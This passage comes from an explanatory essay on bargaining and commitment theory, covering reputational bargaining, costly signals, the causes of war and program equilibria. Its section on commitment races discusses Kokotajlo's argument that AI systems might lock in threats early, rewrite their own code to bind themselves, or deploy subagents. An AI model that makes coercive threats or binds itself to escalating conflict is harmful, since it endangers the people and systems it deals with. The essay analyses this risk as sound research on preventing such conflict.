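Both sides in this example can imitate only a type that demands 60%. Suppose the first side could instead imitate a type that demands 50%, and that it also has a 5% chance of being that type. The first side would now concede at a rate of 0.5 and the second at 0.4. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the result as a race to establish a reputation. If neither side conceded, the second would be certain that the first was committed after about 6 periods, while the first would need about 7.5 periods to be certain about the second. For both reputations to be established at the same time, the second side has to concede immediately with a probability of about 45%. The first side then expects a payoff of about 0.445 instead of 0.4, and the second expects 0.5. If committed types were one in a million, the second side would concede immediately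 about 94% of the time.

Abreu and Gul show that when there are many possible demands to imitate and committed types become very rare, delay and waste disappear. Each side's share is then approximately the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two. Equally patient bargainers get half each, and a bargainer with half the discount rate of his opponent gets two thirds. The order and timing of offers have almost no effect on the outcome, provided both sides can make offers often.

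The range of available demands therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to observe, as is the stage at which a bargainer becomes committed. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version by Shinsuke Kambe in which neither side is committed when it makes its demand, but each may become committed to it afterwards. The two sides then choose demands that add up to exactly the whole, and they agree at once even if the chance of becoming committed is large.

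Alternatives outside the negotiation can also remove the incentive to hold out. Suppose two equally patient sides could each get the equivalent of a 45% share by walking away, and committed types demand 60%. A side convinced its opponent was committed would leave, because 45% is better than the remaining 40%. Imitating a committed type would then drive the opponent away, so both sides do better to show that they are flexible and settle for about half each. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, who proved this result, assumed only one aggressive type on each side. Fanning and Wolitzky think the result matters less when bargainers can also imitate more moderate types.

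Delay can return even when committed types are very rare, if the harm from waiting is about to change. For example, two parties in a divided legislature may both hold out until an election because each hopes the result will make further resistance too damaging for the other. A compromise would benefit both, but offering one gives the opponent a better fallback and so another reason to wait.

All these predictions depend on each side having accurate beliefs about what the other will do. Wolitzky calculated what a bargainer can secure without that assumption, against any uncommitted opponent who responds sensibly to some belief. A bargainer with a 5% chance of becoming committed to whatever he announces can secure 1/(1 − ln 0.05), or about a quarter, of the surplus. That is a lot for such a small chance, but well below the half that equally patient bargainers get in Abreu and Gul's limiting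 case. In laboratory tests, people imitate stubborn opponents but delay more than the theory predicts.

### The commitment race

Abreu and Gul's uncommitted bargainers remain free to concede, so their mistakes mostly cause delay. The danger is greater if bargainers can bind themselves permanently. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems might have both the ability and a strong reason to do so.

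His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent will make threats if it expects them to work. Unless it is worried about its reputation, it will also give in to a credible threat, even if the other side created the situation by bullying it. Whichever agent binds itself first can therefore dictate terms. This leads to a commitment race, in which each side wants to bind itself before the other does, or before learning what the other has done.

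A commitment can come "first" in this argument even if it is made later, as long as the other side predicts it. If Row predicts that Column will throw out its steering wheel tomorrow, Row has the same reason to swerve as if Column had already done so. Thinking carefully about Column can therefore weaken Row's position, and an agent that understands this will want to commit before it has thought very much. It may then choose a commitment that it would have recognised as foolish with a little more thought.

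The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gave a simple case in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in the demand before they learn that their claims add up to 120%. The same problem arises in Schelling's exchange of letters, where the delay is longer.

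Faster verification would narrow the gap, but verification also has to be accurate. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), Wolitzky studied a claimant who takes some resources and a responder who sees only imperfectly how much was taken. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes it more likely. If both sides make claims, each does better when the other can see its claims precisely. An agent that plans to bind itself therefore has a selfish reason to make its commitments easy to inspect, but this does not help once both sides have committed.

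Kokotajlo gave reasons why AI systems might do worse than people, who face similar temptations but fight fairly rarely. He argued that an AI system could make an extreme commitment simply by changing its code, whereas few people can make themselves vow lifelong revenge. He also thought that AI systems might find it easier to make threats credible, have less reason to fear retaliation, and care less about their reputations. But changing its own code does not persuade others that the change is real or permanent. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI system might solve this by deploying subagents that have to follow instructions the other side can audit. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and did not predict that disastrous commitments would be the normal outcome.

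### Waiting to learn and deciding in advance

Agents could avoid bad commitments by learning more before they make any. If both drivers wait and then swerve, each gets 3. But if Column knows that Row will wait to see what Column does and then choose its own best response, Column can throw out its steering wheel and get 5. Row then swerves and gets less than 3.

Row could instead decide in advance how to respond to everything it might learn, and keep to this plan even when what it learns makes another response better. Decision theorists call such a policy "updateless", because the agent judges it by its initial beliefs rather than its updated ones.

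Suppose Row is considering a policy of daring against any driver who has thrown out the wheel. Let *s* be the probability that Column can predict Row's policy and will throw out its wheel only if it expects Row to swerve. In that case Column keeps its wheel and both drivers swerve. Otherwise, Column throws out its wheel regardless. Row's expected payoffs are:

- from resisting, 3*s* − 9(1 − *s*) = 12*s* − 9
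- from giving way, 1

Resisting is better if *s* is above 5/6. It works well against drivers who respond to incentives. But if Row adopts this policy and meets a driver who has no steering wheel and so can't respond, Row must crash, even though swerving would get it 1.

Column may have made its own calculation and thrown out its wheel because it believed most drivers would give way. Each driver's policy might be sensible given the beliefs behind it, yet the two would still collide. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so he saw it as a way to enter the race. Becoming updateless could end the race only if the agents began with similar enough beliefs, or if each could make its policy depend on the other's.

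### Refusing unfair offers at random

A commitment race also requires someone who will give in to the agent that commits first. If aggressive commitments brought no profit, agents would have no reason to hurry. The simplest way to make them unprofitable is to refuse every unfair offer, but each refusal destroys the whole surplus. A responder can also make them unprofitable by refusing only some of the time, which destroys less of the surplus on average.

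Suppose two people have 10 units to divide, both get nothing if they disagree, and the responder considers 5 each to be fair. The proposer insists on keeping 6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p*, which is less than 5 as long as *p* is below 5/6. By accepting with a probability just under 5/6, the responder makes the greedy demand slightly worse than the fair one. The same calculation works for larger demands:

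| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 5/8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | 5 | 0.56 |

A proposer who knows the policy and wants as much as possible will offer 5, so the responder never has to refuse. If the proposer has already committed itself to keeping 6, the responder loses about 0.67 units on average by following the policy instead of accepting 4, but would lose all 4 by refusing outright. The penalty for a small misjudgement is therefore small, which is an advantage over always refusing.

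The responder must be able to commit to this policy. Once the proposer has made its final offer, the responder gets 4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it will be tempted to accept even when its random draw requires it to refuse. The proposer also has to learn or predict the policy before it makes its demand. If it can't, or if it has already committed to demanding 6 whatever happens, the responder gives up some of the surplus without changing the proposer's behaviour.

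### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems each resolve to punish anybody who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, their commitments lead them into war.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose two farms share a well that supplies 10 units of water. The first farm can use at most 5 units and the second can use all 10. Every unit a farm uses is worth the same to it, and neither gets any water without an agreement. The Nash solution gives each farm 5 units, since 5 × 5 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution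 gives each farm two thirds of what it could use, which is 3⅓ units for the first and 6⅔ for the second.

Both standards are defensible. The first farm can argue that it would use every unit of an equal share, so its inability to use more should not count against it. The second can argue that an equal split gives the first farm all it can use and the second only half of what it can use. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their claims total 11⅔ units.

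Suppose both farms randomly refuse some of the offers they consider unfair. The first proposes 5 units each. By the second farm's standard, the first should get only 3⅓ units, so the second accepts with a probability just under 3⅓ divided by 5, or two thirds. On average, about a third of the water's value is lost. If the second farm proposes instead and asks for 6⅔ units, the first accepts with a probability just under three quarters. These losses occur even though neither farm asks for more than it considers fair.

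The first farm could avoid the loss by offering the second 6⅔ units. It would then get 3⅓ for certain, slightly more than it expects from proposing an equal split. But if it always deferred to the other side's standard, its neighbours would have a reason to invent standards that favoured them. In 2021 Julian Stastny and colleagues called this problem normative disagreement, and they saw a trade-off between being hard to exploit and being able to cooperate with agents that hold different standards. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that even advanced AI systems would necessarily agree on a fair division. This is one reason it is interested in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off without settling what is fair.

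An agent that never yields to threats still faces the question of fairness, even though it does not have to decide how to divide anything. It has to decide what counts as harm, which means making somebody worse off than under some baseline. Suppose a supplier has sold parts to a factory for years at $10 each and now says it will stop unless the factory pays $12. If the baseline is continued supply at $10, this is a threat to harm the factory. If the baseline is no trade, the supplier is only offering to sell at $12, and keeping its parts harms nobody. A factory that never yields to threats would refuse under the first baseline and consider the offer under the second.

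Another possible baseline is what the supplier would have done if it had no hope of influencing the factory. If the old price of $10 no longer covers its costs, it would have stopped selling anyway, so by Schelling's definition it is giving a warning. If it still makes a profit at that price, it is making a threat. But the factory may not know the supplier's costs, and a supplier that wants $12 will claim that they have risen.

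The same difficulty arises when the rule becomes a commitment. If Row has vowed to dare against any driver who throws out its steering wheel, and Column then throws out its own, Column may regard Row's vow as a threat to cause a crash, while Row regards the missing wheel as the threat. Unless they agree on what each driver was entitled to do, they can crash because each refuses to yield to what it sees as a threat.

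## What messages and costly signals can convey

Many disputes, like the one between the supplier and the factory, depend on something only one side knows, such as how much a strike would cost it or how well its army would fight. Both sides could often avoid a conflict if the informed side told the other what it knows and the other believed it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war between rational states has to show what stopped them from finding a peaceful settlement or keeping to it, as well as why a state expected to gain from fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon considered three possible reasons why states might still fight: private information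 that a side has reason to misrepresent, agreements that nobody can enforce, and stakes that nobody can divide.

### Private information

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and each would win a fight with probability 0.5. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1, so A expects 0.4 from it. It reduces B's payoff by either 0.05 or 0.3. B knows which, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

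A tough B, whose cost is 0.05, expects 0.45 from fighting and accepts any demand up to 0.55. A weak B, whose cost is 0.3, expects 0.2 and accepts any demand up to 0.8. A's expected payoffs are:

- from demanding 0.55, which both types accept: 0.55
- from demanding 0.8, which only a weak B accepts: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

A therefore demands 0.8, knowing that they will fight half the time. Yet whenever they fight, both A and the tough B would have preferred any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.55.

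B could say that it is tough. If A believed this, it would demand only 0.55, and a weak B would get 0.45 instead of 0.2. A weak B would therefore also say that it is tough, so A learns nothing and still demands 0.8. Fearon proved more generally that if an announcement doesn't itself change B's payoff, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, except in equilibria where A picks its demand at random.

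The fighting in this example also depends on A's power to make a final demand. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an impartial mediator could propose dividing the territory in proportion to military strength, which here means equally. A and both types of B would accept, because each expects less than 0.5 from a fight.

A mediator cannot always prevent a fight when the private information concerns strength. Suppose fighting over a prize worth 1 costs each side 0.1, and B's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. A strong B expects 0.7 from fighting. A does not know which B it faces, so it expects 0.4. No division of the prize gives both that much. A mediator might try to give a strong B more than a weak one, but a weak B would then claim to be strong unless that claim carried some risk of war.

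Fearon's example of hidden strength is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, almost all the historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining Japan's plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

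In July 1914 the problem was hidden resolve, meaning willingness to fight. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

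### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything relevant about each other and still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break an agreement. Fearon applied this idea to a declining state facing a rising one.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 unit a year for two years, and whoever wins a war keeps it for the rest of that time. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year. If B fights now, it expects 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 and A expects 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would do better under an agreement that gave B 0.7 each year, since B would get 1.4 and A 0.6.

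But next year B will expect only 0.1 from fighting, so A will be able to demand 0.9. Even if A gives B all of this year's yield, B gets only 1.1 in total. B therefore attacks now to avoid the bad terms it would have to accept next year, not because it expects A to attack. A might prevent the war by giving up whatever is about to make it stronger. Fearon suggested that this was one purpose of "compensation" in older European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory transferred some of it to their rivals.

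A large advantage in striking first can also make every agreement unenforceable. Suppose two sides must share 1 unit. Each has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it by attacking first, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side then expects 0.6 from a surprise attack, so it will keep an agreement only if its share is at least 0.6, and 1 unit is not enough to give both sides that much. Fearon doubted that striking first is often so valuable, since the states of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought a smaller advantage makes war more likely by reducing the number of agreements that both sides would keep.

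### Stakes that nobody can divide

Two sides may prefer to fight if the only possible settlements give everything to one of them, as when two princes claim the same throne. Fearon found this the least convincing of his three causes of war, because states can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. He cites evidence that Mafia bosses have avoided wars between families by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

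The political scientist Robert Powell pointed out in 2006 that a lottery with the same odds as a war is better for both sides than the war. In the example where each side wins with probability 0.5 and A's cost is 0.1, a coin toss would give A 0.5 on average instead of 0.4. The Effective Altruism Foundation imagines two countries that settle a dispute by drawing a result from a war simulator they both trust. But once the loser knows the result, it may prefer to fight rather than hand over the territory, in which case the obstacle is again enforcement. Some people would also refuse on principle to toss a coin for a holy site, even if the result could be enforced.

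### Agreeing by talking

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked, such as B's claim to be tough. It always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make any of them informative. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard conclusion that cheap talk can support cooperation when the two sides' goals are not too far apart.

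In 1987 the economist Joseph Farrell showed how cheap talk could help players choose among several equilibria. His example was a market with room for only one of the firms considering entry. The mixed-motive game of Holmes and Moriarty is similar. Suppose each man gets 3 if they both get off at his preferred station, 1 if they both get off at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where both randomise without talking first, each goes to his own preferred station with probability 3/4. They meet 37.5% of the time, and each gets 0.75 on average.

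Now let both men name a station at the same moment before they choose. If they name the same one, they both go there. If not, they play as before. Suppose Moriarty names his own favourite with probability *q*. Holmes's expected payoffs are:

- from naming his own favourite, 0.75*q* + 3(1 − *q*)
- from naming Moriarty's, 1*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*)

These are equal when *q* = 0.9. Both men are stubborn most of the time, but they name the same station in 18% of cases, and the chance that they meet rises to about 49%. Each now expects 0.975. Both keep to what they agreed because either would miss the other if he didn't. Further rounds of talk help only slightly, with each man's expected payoff approaching 1, the amount he would get by giving way at once, and the chance of meeting approaching one half.

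The same method fails in the drivers' game. If both drivers name the same intention and then randomise as before, each expects 2.67, which is more than the 1 a driver gets by giving way. Each therefore does better by saying "I will dare" whatever the other says, so neither learns anything from the other's message. This kind of talk helps only if giving way is better than playing without an agreement.

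The drivers could still use words in place of a coin toss. They could agree to call out "heads" or "tails" at the same moment, with Row getting the road if the calls match and Column getting it if they differ. As long as one driver calls at random, the other cannot change the odds. Either way, the agreed outcome is an equilibrium, so neither driver gains by ignoring it. They never crash, and each has an expected payoff of 3. But they must first agree on this procedure, and a driver who thinks he can win outright has no reason to accept it.

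Cheap talk can also show that someone is willing to deal. Fearon mentions a 1989 model by Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a trader can credibly say he is keen to negotiate. Saying so gets him a worse price, so only a trader who badly wants a deal will do it. The weak B had no such reason to be honest, because claiming to be tough improved its terms without making a deal less likely.

### Vague messages from a biased speaker

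When a speaker and a listener want somewhat different things, the speaker can often convey the truth roughly but not precisely. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how precise the speaker can be. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the speaker wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias.

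Suppose a branch manager knows how much money a project needs, which could be anything up to $1 million. Head office wants to pay exactly that amount, and the manager wants $50,000 more, so *b* = 1/20. If the office believed his figure, he would add $50,000. If it then subtracted $50,000 from every request, he would add $100,000, and he could offset any larger deduction the same way, so the office can't rely on a precise figure from him.

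He can still say whether the need is small, medium or large. In the most informative equilibrium, these words have the following meanings:

| Message | True need | Office pays |
|---|---|---|
| Small | below $133,000 | $67,000 |
| Medium | $133,000 to $467,000 | $300,000 |
| Large | above $467,000 | $733,000 |

The office pays the midpoint of each range. A manager whose project needs $133,000 would like to receive $183,000, halfway between the first two payments, so he is indifferent between saying "small" and "medium". If the project needs less, he prefers to say "small" because that payment is closer to the amount he wants. The same reasoning determines the second boundary. Each range is $200,000 wider than the one below it, so larger requests are less precise.

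The number of distinct messages is at most the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 1/20, this expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The manager could use seven messages if he wanted only $10,000 extra, but could convey nothing if he wanted $250,000 extra or more.

Both sides lose from this. With three messages, the office's payment differs from the true need by about $103,000 on average, and from the manager's preferred figure by about $111,000. If he could bind himself to report the exact need, the office would always pay that amount, and he would always get only $50,000 less than he wanted. Economists call models in which a speaker commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts "Bayesian persuasion". The speaker's best rule may reveal only part of the truth. Lin and colleagues point out that a listener can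 refuse to act on the messages, which makes the rule something to bargain over.

### Signals that cost something

A message can be more convincing if a sender of another type would not find it worth the cost. Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 with the example of education. If able workers find it easier to get a degree than less able workers do, employers may pay graduates more even if the degree taught them nothing useful.

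Suppose a government wants to keep an island, which it values at 5 if it is resolved and 2 if it is not. A rival will give up its claim only if it thinks the government is resolved. The government can send a signal that costs 3, such as a large naval exercise. A resolved government gains 5 − 3 = 2 by sending it, and an unresolved one would lose 1. Only a resolved government would send the signal, so the rival can believe it. Both types would send a signal that cost 1, so it would reveal nothing, and neither would send one that cost 6. Any cost between 2 and 5 separates the two types. A resolved government could therefore spend just over 2 and still be believed, so almost a third of the 3 it spends is wasted.

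This works because the resolved government gains more from being believed than an unresolved one does. In the dispute over the territory, by contrast, the tough B gained nothing from being believed, because it got 0.45 whether A demanded 0.55 or the two fought. The weak B would have gained 0.25. A tough B would therefore give up nothing to send a signal that a weak B would willingly give something up to send, so a naval exercise would not have prevented the fight.

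### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by taking an action it must pay for whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it backs down.

The island example can show the difference. Suppose a government that fights keeps the island but loses 4 in the war. A resolved government would rather fight than back down, since it would get 5 − 4 = 1, but an unresolved one would get 2 − 4 = −2. Suppose also that one rival in ten attacks regardless of what it believes, and the others attack unless they expect the government to fight. The government can either spend 3 on a signal or arrange a penalty of 3 for backing down.

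| | Resolved government expects | Unresolved government expects | Who fights if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sinking costs** | 1.6 | 0 (sends no signal) | Resolved only |
| **Tying hands** | 4.6 | 1.6 | Both |

If the government sinks costs, only the resolved type sends the signal, and only that type ever fights. If the government ties its hands, the resolved type loses nothing by doing so, because it would not have backed down anyway. But the unresolved type ties its hands too. If the rival then attacks, the unresolved type fights, because it would lose 3 by backing down and only 2 by fighting. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, but gives way because the penalty for backing down would make even an unresolved government fight, as in the commitments described earlier. If the two types are equally likely, war occurs in 10% of cases when the government ties its hands and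 5% when it sinks costs.

Fearon reached similar conclusions in a more general model. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands made war more likely. They never bluffed by sending either kind of signal and then backing down when challenged.

Real signals often combine a sunk cost with a change in the sender's incentives. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that a country pays for mobilisation whatever happens, but that mobilisation also improves its chance of winning and so makes it more willing to fight. In his model a country can bluff, so its opponent cannot treat even an expensive mobilisation as proof of resolve.

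Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. He added the two missing combinations. "Installment costs" fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. "Reducible costs" are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by carrying out its threat or promise, as with a refundable deposit. A sender who intends to follow through therefore expects to lose less than one who doesn't, which helps the receiver tell them apart.

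### Penalties from an audience

Tying hands requires someone to impose the penalty. In Fearon's theory this is usually a domestic audience, and the loss a leader suffers for backing down from a public threat is called an audience cost. Schelling's union leaders, who stir up their members before wage talks, rely on the same mechanism.

The theory implies that elected leaders can make more credible threats than dictators, because elected leaders are easier to remove, and that a leader who wants to be believed should make the threat in public. A private warning, such as the Russian minister's remark to the ambassador in 1914, creates no audience cost. Like a fine, an audience cost must be large enough to bind the leader, and the opponent must know about it to be deterred.

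Voters' reasons for imposing the penalty are less obvious. When a threat fails and their leader backs down, they may be relieved to have avoided a war. They have a reason to punish him if they want other countries to believe the next threat, or if they take the retreat as a sign of incompetence. But they might equally blame him for making the threat. Fearon acknowledged in his 1995 article that audience costs fall outside a model that treats each state as a single actor, because the leader acts on behalf of a public with its own interests. Researchers still disagree about how often leaders face such costs.

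### When the ability to commit is itself private

Besides its costs, strength and preferences, a bargainer may know better than anyone else how firmly its promises bind it. Li (2026) studied this problem in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, with a borrower who offers a lender an interest rate. If the borrower defaults, a court gives the lender the collateral, whose value only the borrower knows. A borrower with more valuable collateral has more to lose by defaulting, so it can make a more credible promise to repay.

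Each unit lent is worth 2 to the borrower. The lender's costs rise with the size of the loan, so a lender who is certain of repayment lends an amount equal to the interest rate, such as 0.5 at 50%. If everybody could see the collateral, a borrower with at least 0.75 would offer 50% interest, borrow 0.5 and gain 0.25. A borrower with only 0.1 could not credibly promise to repay that much, so it would offer about 9.2%, borrow 0.092 and gain 0.083.

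Now suppose the collateral is hidden. The lender thinks there is an 80% chance that the borrower is strong, with collateral worth 0.75, and a 20% chance that it is weak, with collateral worth 0.1. In one equilibrium, both types offer 50% interest, and the lender lends only 0.2 because it fears a default. The strong borrower repays 0.3 and gains 0.1. The weak borrower gives up its collateral instead of repaying and gains 0.3.

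Li argues that this equilibrium should not last, because the strong borrower could offer slightly less than 20%. If the lender became certain of repayment, he would still lend almost 0.2, and the strong borrower would gain about 0.16. The weak borrower would gain slightly less than the 0.3 it gains now, because the loan would be a little smaller and a lower rate doesn't help a borrower that was never going to pay the interest. The lender should therefore conclude that only a strong borrower would make this offer. This reasoning is called the Intuitive Criterion. It requires the listener, after an unexpected offer, to rule out any type that would lose by making that offer no matter what the listener believed.

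The strong borrower's opportunity eliminates the original equilibrium, in which both types offered 50%, and leaves both types of borrower and the lender worse off. In the only outcome that survives, both types offer 9.2% and gain 0.083, the same as a weak borrower would get if everybody could see its collateral. If the strong borrower now offered 20%, a weak one could gain 0.3 by making the same offer, so the lender has a reason to suspect a weak borrower and lend very little.

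Li proves that the same thing happens in a wider class of contracts. Every type ends up with what the type least able to commit would get if its weakness were public. The proof assumes that:

- The side offering the contract wants the other to do more, but becomes more tempted to break the contract as the other does more.
- Types differ only in what they get by breaking the contract, and nobody can verify this beforehand.
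- Once a side has broken the contract, the promised terms no longer affect either side's payoff.
- Stronger incentives for the other side cost more to provide.

The basic version also assumes that, whenever the first side is indifferent between keeping and breaking the contract, the other side is too. This holds if a default only transfers wealth. Li extends the result to defaults that destroy wealth, as long as the other side does not randomise its response. If the other side can refuse to deal, the market may close even to borrowers who could have got a loan if their collateral had been visible.

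The result does not depend on how common the weak type is. Taken literally, it implies that a one-in-a-million chance that a borrower has almost no collateral would reduce every borrower to the terms such a borrower would get. Few lenders would behave this way, and the prediction relies on lenders applying the Intuitive Criterion very strictly. Li's model also covers only a single deal. In earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does affect the terms, though Li suggests that this may partly reflect the method used to select among equilibria. These contracts promise a reward for an action, so the theorem does not directly apply to threats.

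Within the model, a borrower can benefit from its collateral only if somebody credible rules out the weakest types. Suppose a rating agency certifies that a borrower has collateral of at least 0.4. The borrower can then offer about 31% and gain 0.21, even if the lender cannot tell whether it has 0.4 or 0.75. If the agency instead reported that the borrower very probably has 0.75 but might have only 0.1, its gain would stay at 0.083.

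## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

Li's borrower cannot profit from good collateral because the lender cannot see what binds the borrower. If each side could instead read the other's commitment before either acted, each could make a conditional commitment, binding itself to an action that depends on what the other has committed to do.

A legal contract binds each party only if the other signs too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so they can all charge what a monopolist would. The shops escape a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more.

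In Myerson's prisoner's dilemma, two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 50 while the other player gets 0. When the players move in turn, the second can bring about mutual friendliness by committing to copy the first. But "I will do whatever you do" is too vague when they move at the same time. If both players promise this, mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are equally consistent with their promises. If one promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

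Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. They illustrate this with a divorcing couple who hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire flexible lawyers, each gets 30 instead of 20.

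### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program. Each program receives the text of the other program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

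- If the other program's text is identical to mine, be friendly.
- Otherwise, be aggressive.

The texts match, so both programs are friendly and each player gets 30. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match and the opponent's program is aggressive. The player who switched then gets 20 by being aggressive or 0 by being friendly. A cleverer program would do no better, because the opponent's program checks only whether the texts match. Neither player can therefore gain by switching.

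Two programs that are aggressive whatever they read also form an equilibrium. Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Exact matching is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two people might write versions of the same program that differ slightly, even by just one extra space. Each program would then be aggressive towards the other, and both players would get 20 even though they had the same intention.

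### Checking behaviour instead of text

A program can be more tolerant if it bases its choice on what the other program will do. One design, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

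Let P be the statement "both programs are friendly". If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and be friendly, so P would be true. The FairBots can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove P, so both are friendly even if their source code differs.

However, proofs are hard to find for complicated programs. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

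In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulated program may start another simulation. Eventually one program cooperates without simulating, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains nine simulations on average.

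An opponent can exploit the unconditional friendliness, but only slightly. A program that is always aggressive gets 50 with probability ε and 20 otherwise, or 20 + 30ε on average. If ε is 0.1, it averages 23, less than the 30 it would get by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice as long as ε is below 1/3.

The method can fail with three players. Each program then has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating. They also prove that, without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot support every outcome that exact matching can.

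### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues asked which outcomes conditional commitments can support in general. Take any game with two players and finitely many actions. Let *v*ᵢ be the lowest payoff to which player *j* can hold player *i* when *i* responds as well as possible:

*v*ᵢ = min over σⱼ of [ max over σᵢ of *u*ᵢ(σᵢ, σⱼ) ]

Here σᵢ and σⱼ are the players' strategies, which may be random, and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. Let γ be a joint plan, which gives a probability to each combination of actions. The theorem states that there is a single set of commitment devices with the following property:

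- for every joint plan γ with *u*₁(γ) ≥ *v*₁ and *u*₂(γ) ≥ *v*₂, the game with these devices has an equilibrium in which the players' expected payoffs are *u*₁(γ) and *u*₂(γ).

The players can sustain any payoffs they could reach together, provided each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Either player can decline to commit and just choose an action, and the other player's commitment device cannot respond to that choice.

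In the proof, each device names a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same plan, they add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome from the plan. The draw is fair if at least one player picks their number at random, as when the drivers called "heads" or "tails" at the same moment. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback actions, which the players have chosen to hold each other down to *v*₁ and *v*₂, so a player cannot gain by naming a different plan.

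Tennenholtz had proved a narrower theorem, for programs that randomise independently. The difference matters when the best plan requires players to coordinate their random choices. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, two players get 2 each if both fight over a prize. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. Programs that randomise independently can give each player at most 3⅛ on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8. A joint lottery that picks one player to fight, with equal chances, gives each an average of 5.

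### Choosing among the agreements

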